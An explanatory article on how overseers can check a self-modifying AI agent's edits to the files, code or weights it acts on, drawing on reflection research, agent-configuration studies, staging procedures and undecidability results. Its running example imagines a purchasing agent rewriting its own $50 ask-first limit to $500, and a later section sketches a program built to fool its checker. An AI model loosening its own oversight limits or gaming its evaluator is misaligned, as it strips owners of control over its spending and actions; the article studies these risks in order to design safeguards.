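# Checking a self-modifying AI's edits to the description it acts on

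## Systems that act on a description of themselves

A self-modifying AI system can change the code, text or numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Often it changes a description of itself, such as a program that specifies its next steps, a file of instructions addressed to it, or a written statement of its goal. Because the system acts on that description, changing the description changes the system, and the changed system may then judge the next change. Whoever is responsible for the system therefore has a reason to check a change before it takes effect. Work on such checks comes from mathematical logic, programming-language theory, machine learning and computer security.

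For example, a company might run a purchasing agent, a language model with access to a payment account and suppliers' websites. At the start of each session, the surrounding software loads a text file into the model's input, and one line of that file reads "ask before spending more than $50". The agent orders a $30 box of printer paper on its own, but for a $120 chair it messages the owner and waits. After two months in which the owner has approved every request, the agent proposes a one-character edit that changes 50 to 500. If the edit goes through, the agent will buy the next $120 chair without asking, because it will be following a limit it wrote itself.

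If the company also kept a staff manual about the agent with the same sentence in it, changing 50 to 500 there would only make the manual wrong. The agent would still ask at $50. The file, by contrast, is an *operative self-description* because the agent reads it in order to act. Copying the manual onto the agent's disk would not make it operative unless something the agent did depended on it. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, makes the same distinction. A system can represent a part of itself without being able to change it, or change a part without representing it. Koch calls a modification reflexive only when the system's representation helps to cause the change.

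### Causal connection

In the 1980s, computer scientists studying programs that reason about their own running worked out what links an operative description to its system. Brian Cantwell Smith built 3-Lisp, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, to support such reasoning in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). In a shorter account, *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), he argued that a system needs both a stored account of itself and a systematic link between that account and the system. Without the link, the account is as useless as the speech of a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without noticing that he is an example.

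Smith called the link causal connection and required it to work in both directions, from events to the description and from the description back to events. He compared it to a magic kingdom in which every cake yields its recipe and every recipe yields its cake. In a more practical example, a canoeist capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs a description of what she was doing when she capsized, rather than her name or a general character sketch. She also needs her conclusions to change how she paddles when she gets back in. Smith noted that self-reference in mathematics lacks causal connection in either direction, because mathematical systems do not run.

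3-Lisp supplies both directions through reflective procedures. A processor executes a Lisp program by working through its expressions, using a record of what every variable currently stands for (the environment) and a specification of what remains to be done with the result (the continuation). Ordinarily the program has no access to these. In 3-Lisp a program can call a reflective procedure, which runs one level up, alongside the processor's own code, and receives the environment and continuation as ordinary data. The procedure can inspect and alter them, then let the computation resume from the altered version. For example, a purchasing program could stop just before comparing a price with its limit, find the limit of 50 in its environment, change it to 500 and carry on. The processor's code is itself a 3-Lisp program, which another processor could run, and so on upward. Smith defined the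 language as an infinite tower of such processes, each producing the one below it, and then showed how a finite machine can implement the tower.

Five years after the thesis, Pattie Maes's *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987) defined a reflective system in a way that fits any kind of program. The definition relies on causal connection, which Maes illustrates with a program that steers a robot arm and holds data about the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the data change to match, and if the program changes the data, the arm moves. A reflective system holds data about itself that are causally connected to it in the same way. It therefore always has an accurate representation of itself, and its behaviour always complies with that representation. In Maes's account, the interpreter, the component that executes the program, must guarantee both.

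Maes also distinguished two ways to meet the guarantee, a distinction directly relevant to present-day agents. Most of the languages she surveyed, including 3-Lisp, use procedural reflection, in which the code that represents the interpreter also runs the program. Because there is only one representation, it always matches the system. But that code must be both easy to reason about and efficient to run, and these demands often conflict. In declarative reflection, the self-representation consists of statements about the system, such as that a computation must stay within a time or memory limit. The interpreter then has to find a way to make these statements true. Maes observed that this requires a more intelligent interpreter and left open how far anyone could build one.

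The purchasing agent's line about $50 is a declarative self-description in this sense. It does not specify whether shipping counts, whom to ask, or whether two $40 orders from one supplier on one afternoon amount to a purchase of $80. Plain-language files work because a language model fills such gaps, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that the model will comply with the line. The link from the agent's behavior back to the file is weaker still. If the agent began to buy $80 items without asking, the line would stay at $50 until somebody rewrote it. For agents of this kind, causal connection is a matter of degree and has to be measured.

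### Quoting a description and running it

A system that edits its own description has to handle the description without acting on it while editing it. Lisp allows this through quotation. Given the expression (+ 1 2), Lisp adds the numbers and returns 3. Given '(+ 1 2), with a quotation mark in front, it returns the expression itself, a piece of program in the form of a three-item list that another procedure can count, copy or alter.

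Smith thought that existing Lisps were careless about the difference between an expression and what it stands for. All of them returned 3 for (+ 1 '2), although '2 stands for a numeral, and adding one to a numeral makes no sense. They silently replaced the numeral with the number it stands for. Smith blamed the notion of evaluation, which conflated what an expression stands for with what the processor turns it into. He separated the two in an intermediate dialect, 2-Lisp, and built 3-Lisp on top of it. The mistake is harmless in arithmetic, but in a system that rewrites its own rules, the same kind of mistake would turn a proposed rule into an actual one.

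While the agent's proposed line sits in a message to the owner, it is a quotation. The owner can read it and someone can try it on a copy of the agent, but the agent itself still asks at $50. The new line takes effect once it replaces the old one and the software loads the file. Lisp separates quoted text from running code with a symbol that the processor always applies. A language model has no such symbol. It receives both the current rule and the draft replacement as text, and only the surrounding words identify one of them as a draft.

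### The parts of a self-edit

The interpreter is whatever turns a description into behaviour. For program code, it is a processor, which works only on the form of the symbols. Smith thought the word "interpreter" was almost a joke in this case, because a Lisp processor returns 5 for (+ 2 3) without understanding that the numeral 2 denotes the number two. For the purchasing agent, the interpreter is the language model, and how it responds to the word "ask" depends on its training and the rest of its input.

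A self-edit is a change to an operative self-description that the system itself proposes or makes. If the owner opens the file and types 500, the text changes in the same way, but this is configuration rather than a self-edit. Activation is when the interpreter begins to act on the edited description. For the purchasing agent, this happens at the start of the next session, some time after the file is saved, and the edit doesn't affect any purchases until then.

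The checker is the procedure that decides whether a self-edit may be activated. It could be the owner, a script that rejects any limit above $100, a second language model, or the agent itself. Smith described an early version of the difficulty with having the agent check itself. A reflective system needs a vantage point with the right mix of connection and detachment, and programmers who write debuggers face this problem. A debugger that runs in the same process as the program it examines has to avoid interfering with its own records in memory, or it will disturb what it is examining. An agent that judges an edit to its instructions has a similar problem, because those instructions also shape its judgement.

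Finally, the checker applies a criterion that the edit must meet, and the choice of criterion can decide the outcome. Raising the limit to $500 does well if the criterion is to interrupt the owner as seldom as possible, but fails if the criterion is that no purchase above $100 goes through unapproved. Koch separates the criterion from both the rule being revised and the mechanism that revises it, and adds that any definite evaluation needs some standard that stays fixed while the evaluation lasts. That standard may itself be revised later. If the agent's file had also contained the line "show every change to this file to the owner", an edit to that line would have changed how every later edit was handled, without changing any purchase.

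### Code, instruction files and weights

Program code is the oldest kind of operative self-description. If the company had written its purchasing agent as an ordinary program, the limit would be a constant in the source code, and a program with permission to overwrite its own source could change it. Koch counts the Gödel machine as a system of this kind. It is Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself after proving that the rewrite is useful. One advantage of code is that the interpreter is fixed and well documented. Editing the program also does not change the machinery that runs it. Smith ran his reflective language on a PDP-10, a mainframe computer of the period, and pointed out that this did not make the PDP-10 reflective.

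Most people now encounter such descriptions as instruction files. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging channels, a file system, scheduled tasks and long-term memory. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a study of what goes wrong when OpenClaw agents run for two weeks among people trying to break them, but it also describes the files that configure an agent. All are plain text, and the agent can modify all of them, including its own operating instructions.

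| File | What it contains | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions: rules of behaviour, priorities, use of memory | Every turn |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and behavioural boundaries | Every turn |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, self-description and emoji | Every turn |
| TOOLS.md | Notes on local tools and conventions | Every turn |
| USER.md | Information about the user | Every turn |
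| HEARTBEAT.md | A checklist for periodic background check-ins | Every turn |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts, preferences and decisions | Private sessions only |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | A script for first-time setup, which the agent is told to delete afterwards | New workspaces only |

Which lines take effect depends on how OpenClaw uses each file. It cuts a file off at a configurable length, 20,000 characters by default, and the model does not receive the rest by this route. A spending limit recorded in MEMORY.md would be in the model's input during a private conversation but not in a group chat. TOOLS.md contains guidance about tools but does not control which tools the agent has, so deleting the payment tool from that file would not stop the agent from making payments.

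Accounts differ on when an edit to the files takes effect. Shapira and colleagues, working from the documentation of a February 2026 version, report that the software inserts the files on every turn. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which used a later version, describes the files as loading at the start of a session. Under the first account, an agent that rewrites its spending limit could act on the new figure in its next turn. Under the second, the owner has until the next session to notice the change.

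The experiment by Wilson and colleagues indicates how strongly such a file can govern behaviour. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, with about 400 sessions each. Five of the agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in SOUL.md. The agent whose file called for rare and confident pronouncements averaged 9 words per post or comment, the one whose file made it an explainer averaged 261, and one with the default file averaged 92. The file almost certainly affected how the agents wrote. These numbers may overstate its influence, since the message that woke each of these agents told it to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", and only one agent had each personality. Length is also easy for a file to control, and compliance with a spending limit might be harder. None of these agents edited its own SOUL.md, because Wilson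 and colleagues had withheld permission to write to it.

Weights, the learned numbers inside a neural network, fit the idea of a self-description least well. Suppose the company periodically retrains the purchasing agent's model on records of the agent's own sessions, and in many of those records the owner approved a purchase within seconds. The retrained model might ask less often, even though the file would still read 50 and no line anywhere would read 500. The weights are operative, since the machine reads them to produce every word, but neither the owner nor the agent can read a spending policy from them. In Koch's terms, this is a blind modification, because the update changes the rule without using any representation of it. Whether it is also a self-edit depends on what counts as the system. It arguably is if the system includes the pipeline that collects the model's output and retrains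 it, but not if the system is only the model and the trainer is outside it.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, distinguishes editing the self-description, which changes the instruction, from changing the weights, which changes what interprets it. Retraining may therefore change the system's behaviour even if the text file stays the same. Tallam uses the term "autopoietic closure" for the point at which an agent's output becomes part of the data that reshapes it. The worry is a loop in which the system becomes more consistent with itself and less responsive to outside correction.

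### Self-description as constitution

Tallam's argument about text files starts from a comparison with people. Someone can write in a diary that he is now a careful spender and wake the next morning as careless as before. Tallam holds that this gap between describing oneself differently and becoming different is useful, because it gives other people time to notice a change, negotiate over it and hold the person to account. The gap is much smaller for an agent that loads its self-description into every interaction. A new description may change its behaviour at once, so the description works more like a constitution than an aspiration. This removes the friction that slows human change, and an agent that can rewrite the file can choose what kind of agent will act later. Its overseers therefore cannot assume that the agent now running is the one they approved.

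A small test by Tallam is relevant to the claim that editing an agent's self-description changes its behavior immediately. The test compared two versions of an agent, one with a self-description that stressed careful reasoning and open uncertainty, and one with an edited description that stressed quick, decisive answers with few caveats. Both answered five ambiguous work problems, such as how to handle a suspicious payment, with no memory of earlier sessions. A second model scored the answers. The average score for the trait that the edited description asked for rose from 2.0 to 7.0, while the score for acknowledging uncertainty fell from 7.0 to 4.0. Five problems and one model family are thin evidence, and a person, not the agent, wrote both descriptions. Still, the result fits the claim, because the behavior changed with the edit, before the agent could learn anything.

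The comparison needs qualifying. People also bind themselves in writing, through contracts and standing orders, though these usually hold because somebody else enforces them. The file is only one of several layers in a persistent agent, and Tallam grants that a model's training often outweighs the file's text, so a line telling an agent to ignore its safety training will not usually work. The word "constitution" is also misleading, because countries generally make their constitutions harder to amend than their ordinary laws. The default OpenClaw arrangement has no such protection, so the agent can rewrite its operating instructions just by saving a file.

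An amendment procedure would have to be added from outside. In the case of the purchasing agent, the owner can see the whole edit and still not know its effect. She does not know how many purchases will fall between $50 and $500, whether suppliers will start to offer goods at $499, or whether the model will take the higher limit as a sign that she wants fewer questions in general. She could find out by letting the edit run, but by then it would already have taken effect. Anyone designing the procedure would therefore have to settle whether a self-edit can be checked before its activation, who or what should check it, and against which criterion.

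## Finding which representation governs behaviour

Changing 50 to 500 in the purchasing agent's file alters what it buys only if that line makes it stop at $50. The agent may instead stop there because its memory contains a note that the owner dislikes surprises, or because its training made it careful with other people's money whatever the file says. In either case the edit would change less than it appears to, while an update to the memory or the model could change a great deal without changing the file. Anyone checking an edit therefore first needs to know how far the edited text governs the behaviour.

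### Five layers that can change

Tallam sorts the candidates into five layers. Pretraining gives the model its general abilities, and post-training alignment shapes its defaults, such as what it refuses to do. Self-narrative covers character files, role prompts and similar text. Memory covers the agent's stored records and its procedures for choosing what to store and retrieve. Weight modification covers changes to the network during deployment, such as when the agent fine-tunes itself on its own output.

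An overseer can compare two versions of a character file line by line, and reject the new one or restore the old one. She can also read the agent's memory, but reading an entry does not tell her how strongly it will affect a later decision. For changes to the weights, she has to rely on saved checkpoints, tests of behaviour and an approval step outside the agent. For pretraining and post-training, she can only evaluate the finished model.

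To compare the layers, Tallam gives each one four numbers between 0 and 1: how often it changes (μ), how observable it is (o), how reversible a change is (r), and how strongly a change affects what happens downstream (c). These combine into a "governance load":

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

The constant ε, here 0.05, keeps the result finite for a layer that nobody can observe.

| Layer | Rate of change (μ) | Coupling (c) | Reversibility (r) | Observability (o) | Load (g) |
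|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight modification | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The load is 0.02 for self-narrative (1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025, divided by 1.05), 0.61 for memory (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.364, divided by 0.60) and 0.90 for weights (0.18 divided by 0.20). The self-narrative, a text file, changes most often but has the lowest load because an overseer can see and undo every change.

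Tallam describes the inputs as illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The low figure for self-narrative depends heavily on its reversibility of 0.95. At 0.5 the load would be ten times as high, and Tallam's revert experiments suggest that restoring a file does not fully restore behaviour. The coupling of 0.50 is also a guess. Someone checking an edit needs to find out the actual coupling, which probably differs from one line of a file to the next.

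At present, training often affects behaviour more than the file does, but Tallam notes that a different layer could have the most influence once agents modify their own weights. The layers also affect each other: a new self-description changes what an agent notices and therefore what it stores, and the stored records may later become training data. Tallam therefore separates total drift, a weighted sum of the changes in all five layers, from the drift that overseers can observe. An overseer who takes an unchanged SOUL.md as proof of an unchanged agent is considering only observable drift. If she also rewards the agent for keeping that file stable, changes are likely to accumulate in layers she watches less closely, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

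### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

Koch sorts changes by the role of the thing that changes, whereas Tallam sorts them by location. A rule constrains how the system operates, a mechanism can transform a rule, and a criterion selects among possible transformations. In ordinary machine learning, the weights act as rules, the optimiser is the mechanism and the loss function is the criterion. An instruction file can contain all three as neighbouring lines of text. Koch distinguishes four regimes by the deepest thing that changes.

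| Regime | What changes | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing in the organisation of the system | It buys paper under the existing limit |
| Local | A low-level rule | The limit goes from $50 to $500 |
| Structural | A control rule or a mechanism | It proposes a new limit after two approvals, where it used to wait for ten |
| Evaluative | The criterion | It stops judging limits by how seldom they interrupt the owner and starts judging them by money saved |

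Koch knows of no uncontroversial case of the evaluative regime in current AI, and any such case also raises the problem of which criterion should approve the new criterion. Koch counts a line about how to judge edits as a criterion only if it has actually been used to select edits, so an agent with write access to its instructions does not enter this regime merely by rewriting such a line.

The depth of a change does not show whether the system represents what it is changing. Representing something also does not give the system control over it. A person with a complete map of their brain's connections could not use it to alter a chosen synapse, and the purchasing agent may be able to state its limit correctly without having permission to write to the file. An engineer's ability to read the model's weights is not evidence that the model represents them.

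As with retraining, whether a change to the file counts as self-modification depends on what we include in the system, because Koch requires that the system's own operation produce the change. If the system is only the language model, the purchasing agent never modifies itself, since the weights stay fixed during a session and the file is outside the system. If the system also includes the surrounding software and the file, raising the limit is self-modification. Koch warns that widening the boundary changes the object of study and does not show that the model alone has gained any new power. For a checker, it makes sense to include everything that the agent can write to and later read. Otherwise the checker could miss an agent that leaves the limit at $50 but records in its memory that the owner no longer minds larger purchases.

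### A procedure for testing an edit

Koch reports no experiments but proposes two "discriminants", tests for telling apart modifications that look alike. One identifies what changed, and the other separates what a system represents from what it controls. Applied to the purchasing agent, they give a procedure along these lines:

1. Make three copies of the agent with the same model version, memory, tools and conversation history. Leave the line about $50 in one copy, change it to $500 in another and delete it from the last.
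2. Offer all three the same purchases, at $30, $120, $480 and $900. Repeat each offer many times, because a language model's output varies between runs.
3. Compare the prices at which they ask. If the copies behave alike, something other than the line governs these purchases.
4. Correct the original and the edited copy in the same way, for instance by refusing a particular kind of chair. Count how many corrections each one needs before it changes its behaviour, and repeat this with software and travel.

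Koch calls the last step a transfer test. A local change should alter what the agent does but leave how it learns roughly unchanged. If the edited copy needs many more corrections than the original across all these kinds of purchase, the edit has also changed how the agent learns, so it is structural.

The second discriminant needs separate measurements. The owner can ask the agent what its limit is, check whether the agent has write access, and tell a copy of the agent that its current limit is different to see whether the copy proposes a different edit. Only the last test bears on whether the agent's representation of its limit helps to cause the edit.

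Holding everything else fixed is hard because the copies begin to store different memories as soon as they run. Clearing the memory between trials isolates the edit's direct effect but hides any effect that works through memory.

### Experiments with agents' files

A software fault produced a fairly clean version of this test. In February 2026 an agent named Paul, which ran Claude Opus 4.5 on a customised OpenClaw installation, began to refer to Paul as someone else after a series of automated check-ins. The software supplied the persona when it started a session but not when it resumed one. The earlier conversation, in which the agent had spoken as Paul, was still in the model's input. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected the check-ins, but found no failures in 46 trials that kept the persona in the system prompt, the instructions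 a model receives before the conversation.

When Fraile Navarro reproduced this arrangement, 37 of 40 sessions failed, for example by treating Paul as a third party or denying access to the chat channel. None of 20 sessions failed when the software supplied the persona on every turn. Restoring the persona for the final question prevented the failure in all ten sessions tested. The resumed sessions had also lost the check-in instructions and the channel details, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the persona's effect, but restoring the prompt without its explicit channel hint worked equally well.

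The persona was thus in both the system prompt and the conversation, but only the copy in the system prompt reliably governed behaviour. The conversation was sometimes enough to maintain the persona, and none of 20 agents lost it after an exchange with a person that contained many references to it. The loss could also be hard to notice. Of 18 agents that returned to normal conversation after the user contradicted them, only 1 still identified as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with all 17 in the control group. Finding the $50 line in the purchasing agent's input would therefore not establish that the line governs anything.

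In a much larger experiment, McMillan (2026, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*) tested whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows an easily checked rule in CLAUDE.md, a file it reads at the start of a session. The rule was to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, which produced 16,050 functions, on two codebases with five tasks and three models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the file, none of the 524 functions in the main baseline had the comment. With a 250-line file that contained the rule near the top, 67.7% of 529 functions did. The rule clearly affected the agent's behaviour, but the agent did not always follow it.

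McMillan then varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files and the presence of a contradictory rule in a second file. None had a detectable effect. Compliance was 63.7% without the contradiction and 64.1% with it. The evidence for no effect is fairly strong for length and contradiction, but effects of position or number of files below about six percentage points could have gone undetected. These results seem at odds with Anthropic's documentation, which dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) quote in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*. It recommends fewer than 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. McMillan's contradictory rule was a general ban on such comments inside functions, and a more direct contradiction might have had more effect.

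The task mattered far more, with compliance ranging from 45.1% when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar to 84.4% when it built a button. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by 5.6% for each further function. If the odds fell steadily at that rate, an agent that complied 80% of the time on its first function would comply about 64% of the time on its fifteenth. The actual decline was uneven and did not appear in every task. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs replication. With the same file, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% of functions, 12.8 percentage points below Sonnet 4.6.

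Wilson and colleagues, whose Moltbook agents wrote at such different lengths when only SOUL.md varied, also ran two parallel comparisons. In one, four agents kept the default files but used other models. In the other, four agents kept the default model but had different operating rules in AGENTS.md, with more or less autonomy and with or without memory. Each range below includes the default agent.

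| What varied | Words per post or comment | Questions as a share of sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 9–261 | 0–23% | 4–9 |
| Model | 92–216 | 0–8% | 1–8 |
| AGENTS.md and memory | 66–93 | 5–19% | 4–11 |

The persona file had the largest effect on length, but the model and the operating rules had more effect on how many communities an agent joined. So which representation governs depends on the behaviour. As with the persona files, one agent per setting is weak evidence. The message that woke the agents also differed between experiments, and the agents without memory had their memory files wiped each session, which changes more than the description.

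A line's effect can also depend on text in another file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. They ran Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, 320 times in total. Normally, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the instruction file. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of its 80 runs, but most of its choices followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

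Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's general instruction file, which is separate from the project's own file, giving existing code precedence over documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Their explanation is that the software presents the project's file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. The added sentence made following the code an instruction too. Comparing versions of the project's file would have shown no change, although most of the agents' choices had reversed.

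### Files that agents read but only partly obey

Partial compliance is harder to detect than a file that never loads. About two thirds of the sessions with the file in McMillan's main set contained at least one function without the required comment. After the first omission, the agent still complied in 55% of the remaining functions, so it had not simply dropped the rule. Asking the agent about the rule would not have established whether it was following it, because 28% of functions still lacked the comment in sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction.

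*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in real projects, comparing 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 sets of code changes by agents in 268 repositories. The agents followed instructions more often than not, but individual instructions tended to be either consistently effective or almost never effective. Some of this split may be an artefact, because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant set of changes, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%.

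Many instructions were also impossible to check from the agents' output. Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and could write accepted tests for 4,123. For example, the finished files don't show whether an agent followed an instruction to run a program that checks code style. The purchasing agent's limit is easier to check, because the owner can compare payments with the messages she received. If she told the agent to compare three suppliers before buying, there might be no record of whether it did.

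Text and behaviour can also change independently over time. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that personas drifted during long coding sessions in tests of 23 models, and that summarising the earlier conversation did not reliably reset them. In the *MicroVerse* (2026) simulation, 25 agents can revise their own identity profiles, and the researchers track changes in the moral boundaries the agents write down. The researchers caution that a revised profile does not by itself show that an agent acts differently.

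Suppose a script approves a new line for the purchasing agent, "ask before spending more than $100", because it is clear and the figure is within the permitted range. If the agent follows the line two times in three, about 10 of the next 30 purchases above $100 will go through without a question. An owner who watched only three such purchases would have about a 30% chance of seeing the agent ask every time. An edit to a line that has no effect on the current model will also pass a test of behaviour, because nothing changes, but the line could start to matter when the company switches models. The result of a check therefore holds only for the combination of text, model, memory and loading software that the owner tested.

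When a rule must hold every time, McMillan recommends enforcing it outside the text, for example with software that intercepts the agent's tool calls. The company could set its payment system to refuse any purchase above $50 without the owner's approval. Then, even if the agent wrote 500 in its file, it couldn't buy the $120 chair on its own. The company would instead need to protect the payment system's setting from the agent's edits.

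## Keeping an edit inactive while it is checked

A description, like the staff manual, has no effect until an interpreter acts on it. The owner of the purchasing agent can therefore try out a $500 limit in a draft that the software never loads, without letting the agent spend $500.

O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, relies on the same fact in SPELL, a dialect of Lisp for AI agents. A model that uses SPELL writes a program whose text can become part of the model's input on the next turn. The model then extends the text, and the software runs all of it again. If the old text contained a command to order paper, the second run would order the paper again. SPELL programs therefore produce such commands as quoted expressions, and the software evaluates only the last one, so an old command stays in the text as inert data once the model adds a new one. Anyone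 who runs a copy of an agent has to solve the same problem, because the copy may contain reminders or half-finished orders that it would carry out a second time.

### A staging procedure

Staging means preparing and checking a change away from the system that will use it. For the purchasing agent, it takes five steps:

1. Take a snapshot of everything that affects the agent's behaviour, including its files, memory, model version and loading software. Without a complete record, the owner can't tell whether a difference in behaviour comes from the edit.
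2. Copy the snapshot and apply the edit to the copy. The two agents must not share a memory store, or whatever the copy records during the test will reach the live agent.
3. Run the copy in isolation, with a simulated payment account and simulated suppliers, so that its purchases have no effect outside the test.
4. Compare the results with the criterion, and approve or refuse this exact text. The software should store a fingerprint of the approved version, since an agent that can still write to the draft could change it after approval.
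5. Switch atomically, so that the live agent loads either the complete old version or the complete new one.

The last step matters when an edit has several parts. Suppose the agent proposes raising its spending limit in one file and adding a rule in another that it must report every purchase it makes without asking first. If the software loads the files when only the first has changed, the agent gets the higher limit without the duty to report. The checker also has to stay outside the copy, in a layer that the edit cannot change. A checker that examines only the text, such as a script that rejects any limit above $100, can skip the isolated run.

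### When an edit takes effect

How much time a checker has depends on where the system writes its edits. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early language-model agent that leaves almost no time for checking. The agent is a Python program that replaces its own functions in memory while it runs, a technique called monkey patching. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but, unlike that machine, installs changes without proving anything about them. Its main function calls itself repeatedly, and on each pass the language model can read the agent's code, overwrite it, score the current problem-solving method on practice problems, or start the next pass, which runs the edited code.

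The design has no separate checker between the overwriting and the next pass, though one could intervene there. The agent also scores a new problem-solving method only after installing it, so the test already runs the edited system. In 92 of 100 trials on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the agent's changes temporarily lowered its score. In 14 trials, it finished below its starting score. In four, it stopped unexpectedly, typically because it had damaged the code it used to improve itself and so could not repair the damage.

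Most trials still ended with an improvement, because the agent could correct a bad change or go back to an earlier method. Much of this recovery depended on a mechanism that caught errors and included the error message in the next pass. Without it, accuracy on MGSM fell from 64.2% to 49.4%. Recovering after a mistake is good enough for practice problems, but a purchasing agent might order the chairs before it noticed anything wrong. Yin and colleagues recommend modifying the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and restricting what the agent may change.

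Other systems write a modified copy and run it as a separate process, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it scores modified coding agents on benchmarks. The original keeps running its old code, so the check can take as long as needed, and rejecting the edit means discarding only the copy. The last chance to block the edit is just before the copy takes over the original's work or gains access to real accounts. Because the edited code runs during the test, the isolation has to work from the start.

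When an agent edits an instruction file, the checker has until the software next loads the file to review the edit. For an OpenClaw agent, that could be at the next session or as soon as the next turn, depending on which account of the software is right. The edit is already in the file that the software loads, so it will take effect unless someone intervenes. To keep edits inactive by default, the company could make the agent write proposed edits to a folder that the software never loads. It would also have to remove the agent's permission to write to the live file, as Wilson and colleagues did with SOUL.md in their experiment.

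### The limit on checkers

Staging gives a checker time and a copy to work with, but no method can answer certain questions correctly for every program. Suppose the company rewrites the purchasing agent as an ordinary program and lets it propose any other program as its replacement. The owner wants a checker that approves a replacement if it never spends more than $50 without asking, and refuses it otherwise. She also wants the checker to answer every time and always be right.

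Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no checker can determine for every program whether it ever spends more than $50 without asking. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and a checker can always find out whether a program contains the number 500.

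A replacement program that consults the checker about itself shows why the owner's checker cannot exist:

```
verdict = check(my own source code)
if verdict is "approve":
    buy the $120 chair without asking
otherwise:
    ask the owner first
```

A program can obtain its own source code, for which SPELL has a built-in form, and run the checker on it. If the checker approves the program, the program buys the chair without asking, so the approval was wrong. If the checker refuses, the program always asks, so the refusal was wrong. If the checker never finishes, the program waits forever and buys nothing, so it follows the rule but the checker has not answered. This diagonal argument works against any checker, because anyone can write such a program using that checker.

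Hiding the checker from the agent would not remove the limit. A replacement could first search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and, if it found one, buy a chair without asking. The replacement never refers to the checker, but to judge it correctly, the checker would have to settle the conjecture. Any computation could take the place of the search, so a perfect checker would have to decide whether an arbitrary computation ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

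*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies the diagonal argument to agents that accept an edit only if it is an improvement. It proves that no general method can judge every candidate correctly by constructing one that is good if the checker rejects it and bad if the checker accepts it, which the paper treats as the formal counterpart of an agent gaming its evaluator. The paper also proves that no general method exists for finding even a single improvement, because the mechanism that proposes candidates can make them depend on the searcher's decision.

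*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows that even when a program is known to have some property now, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will still have that property after its next self-modification. The paper concludes that a system cannot have both lasting, algorithmically verifiable safety and unrestricted self-modification.

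### What a checker can still decide

That conclusion follows only if the checker must answer correctly about every possible edit. Many edits are easy to check. If the purchasing program compares each price with one constant and nothing else affects the decision to ask, anyone who reads it can tell what changing 50 to 500 will do.

The company can also restrict the language in which the agent writes its edits. If an edit may only replace the limit with a whole number from 0 to 100, there are 101 possible edits, and the company could check all of them in advance. These edits exclude the program that consults the checker. Limiting running time helps too, because the checker can find out whether a program breaks the rule within its first 10,000 steps on a given order by running it for that many steps.

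Finally, a checker may refuse any program it cannot decide about. If it refuses the program that consults it, the program will ask before buying the chair. The refusal is then a mistake, since the program would have followed the rule, but the company loses only an acceptable edit. Wrongly approving a program could cost it a great deal of money. A checker can therefore avoid ever approving a bad edit, but one that did so by refusing everything would be useless, so the practical question is how many good edits it refuses.

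*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) studies agents that combine a fixed language model with a general-purpose computer. It proves that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's context, numerical values and running time are all bounded, the question becomes decidable but is still PSPACE-complete, even when the checker has a full description of the agent. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

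The checker can't try every input, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the units of text it reads) has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens. But PSPACE-completeness concerns the hardest cases, which may never come up. The checker can still finish checking an edit quickly if the edit has a simple structure.

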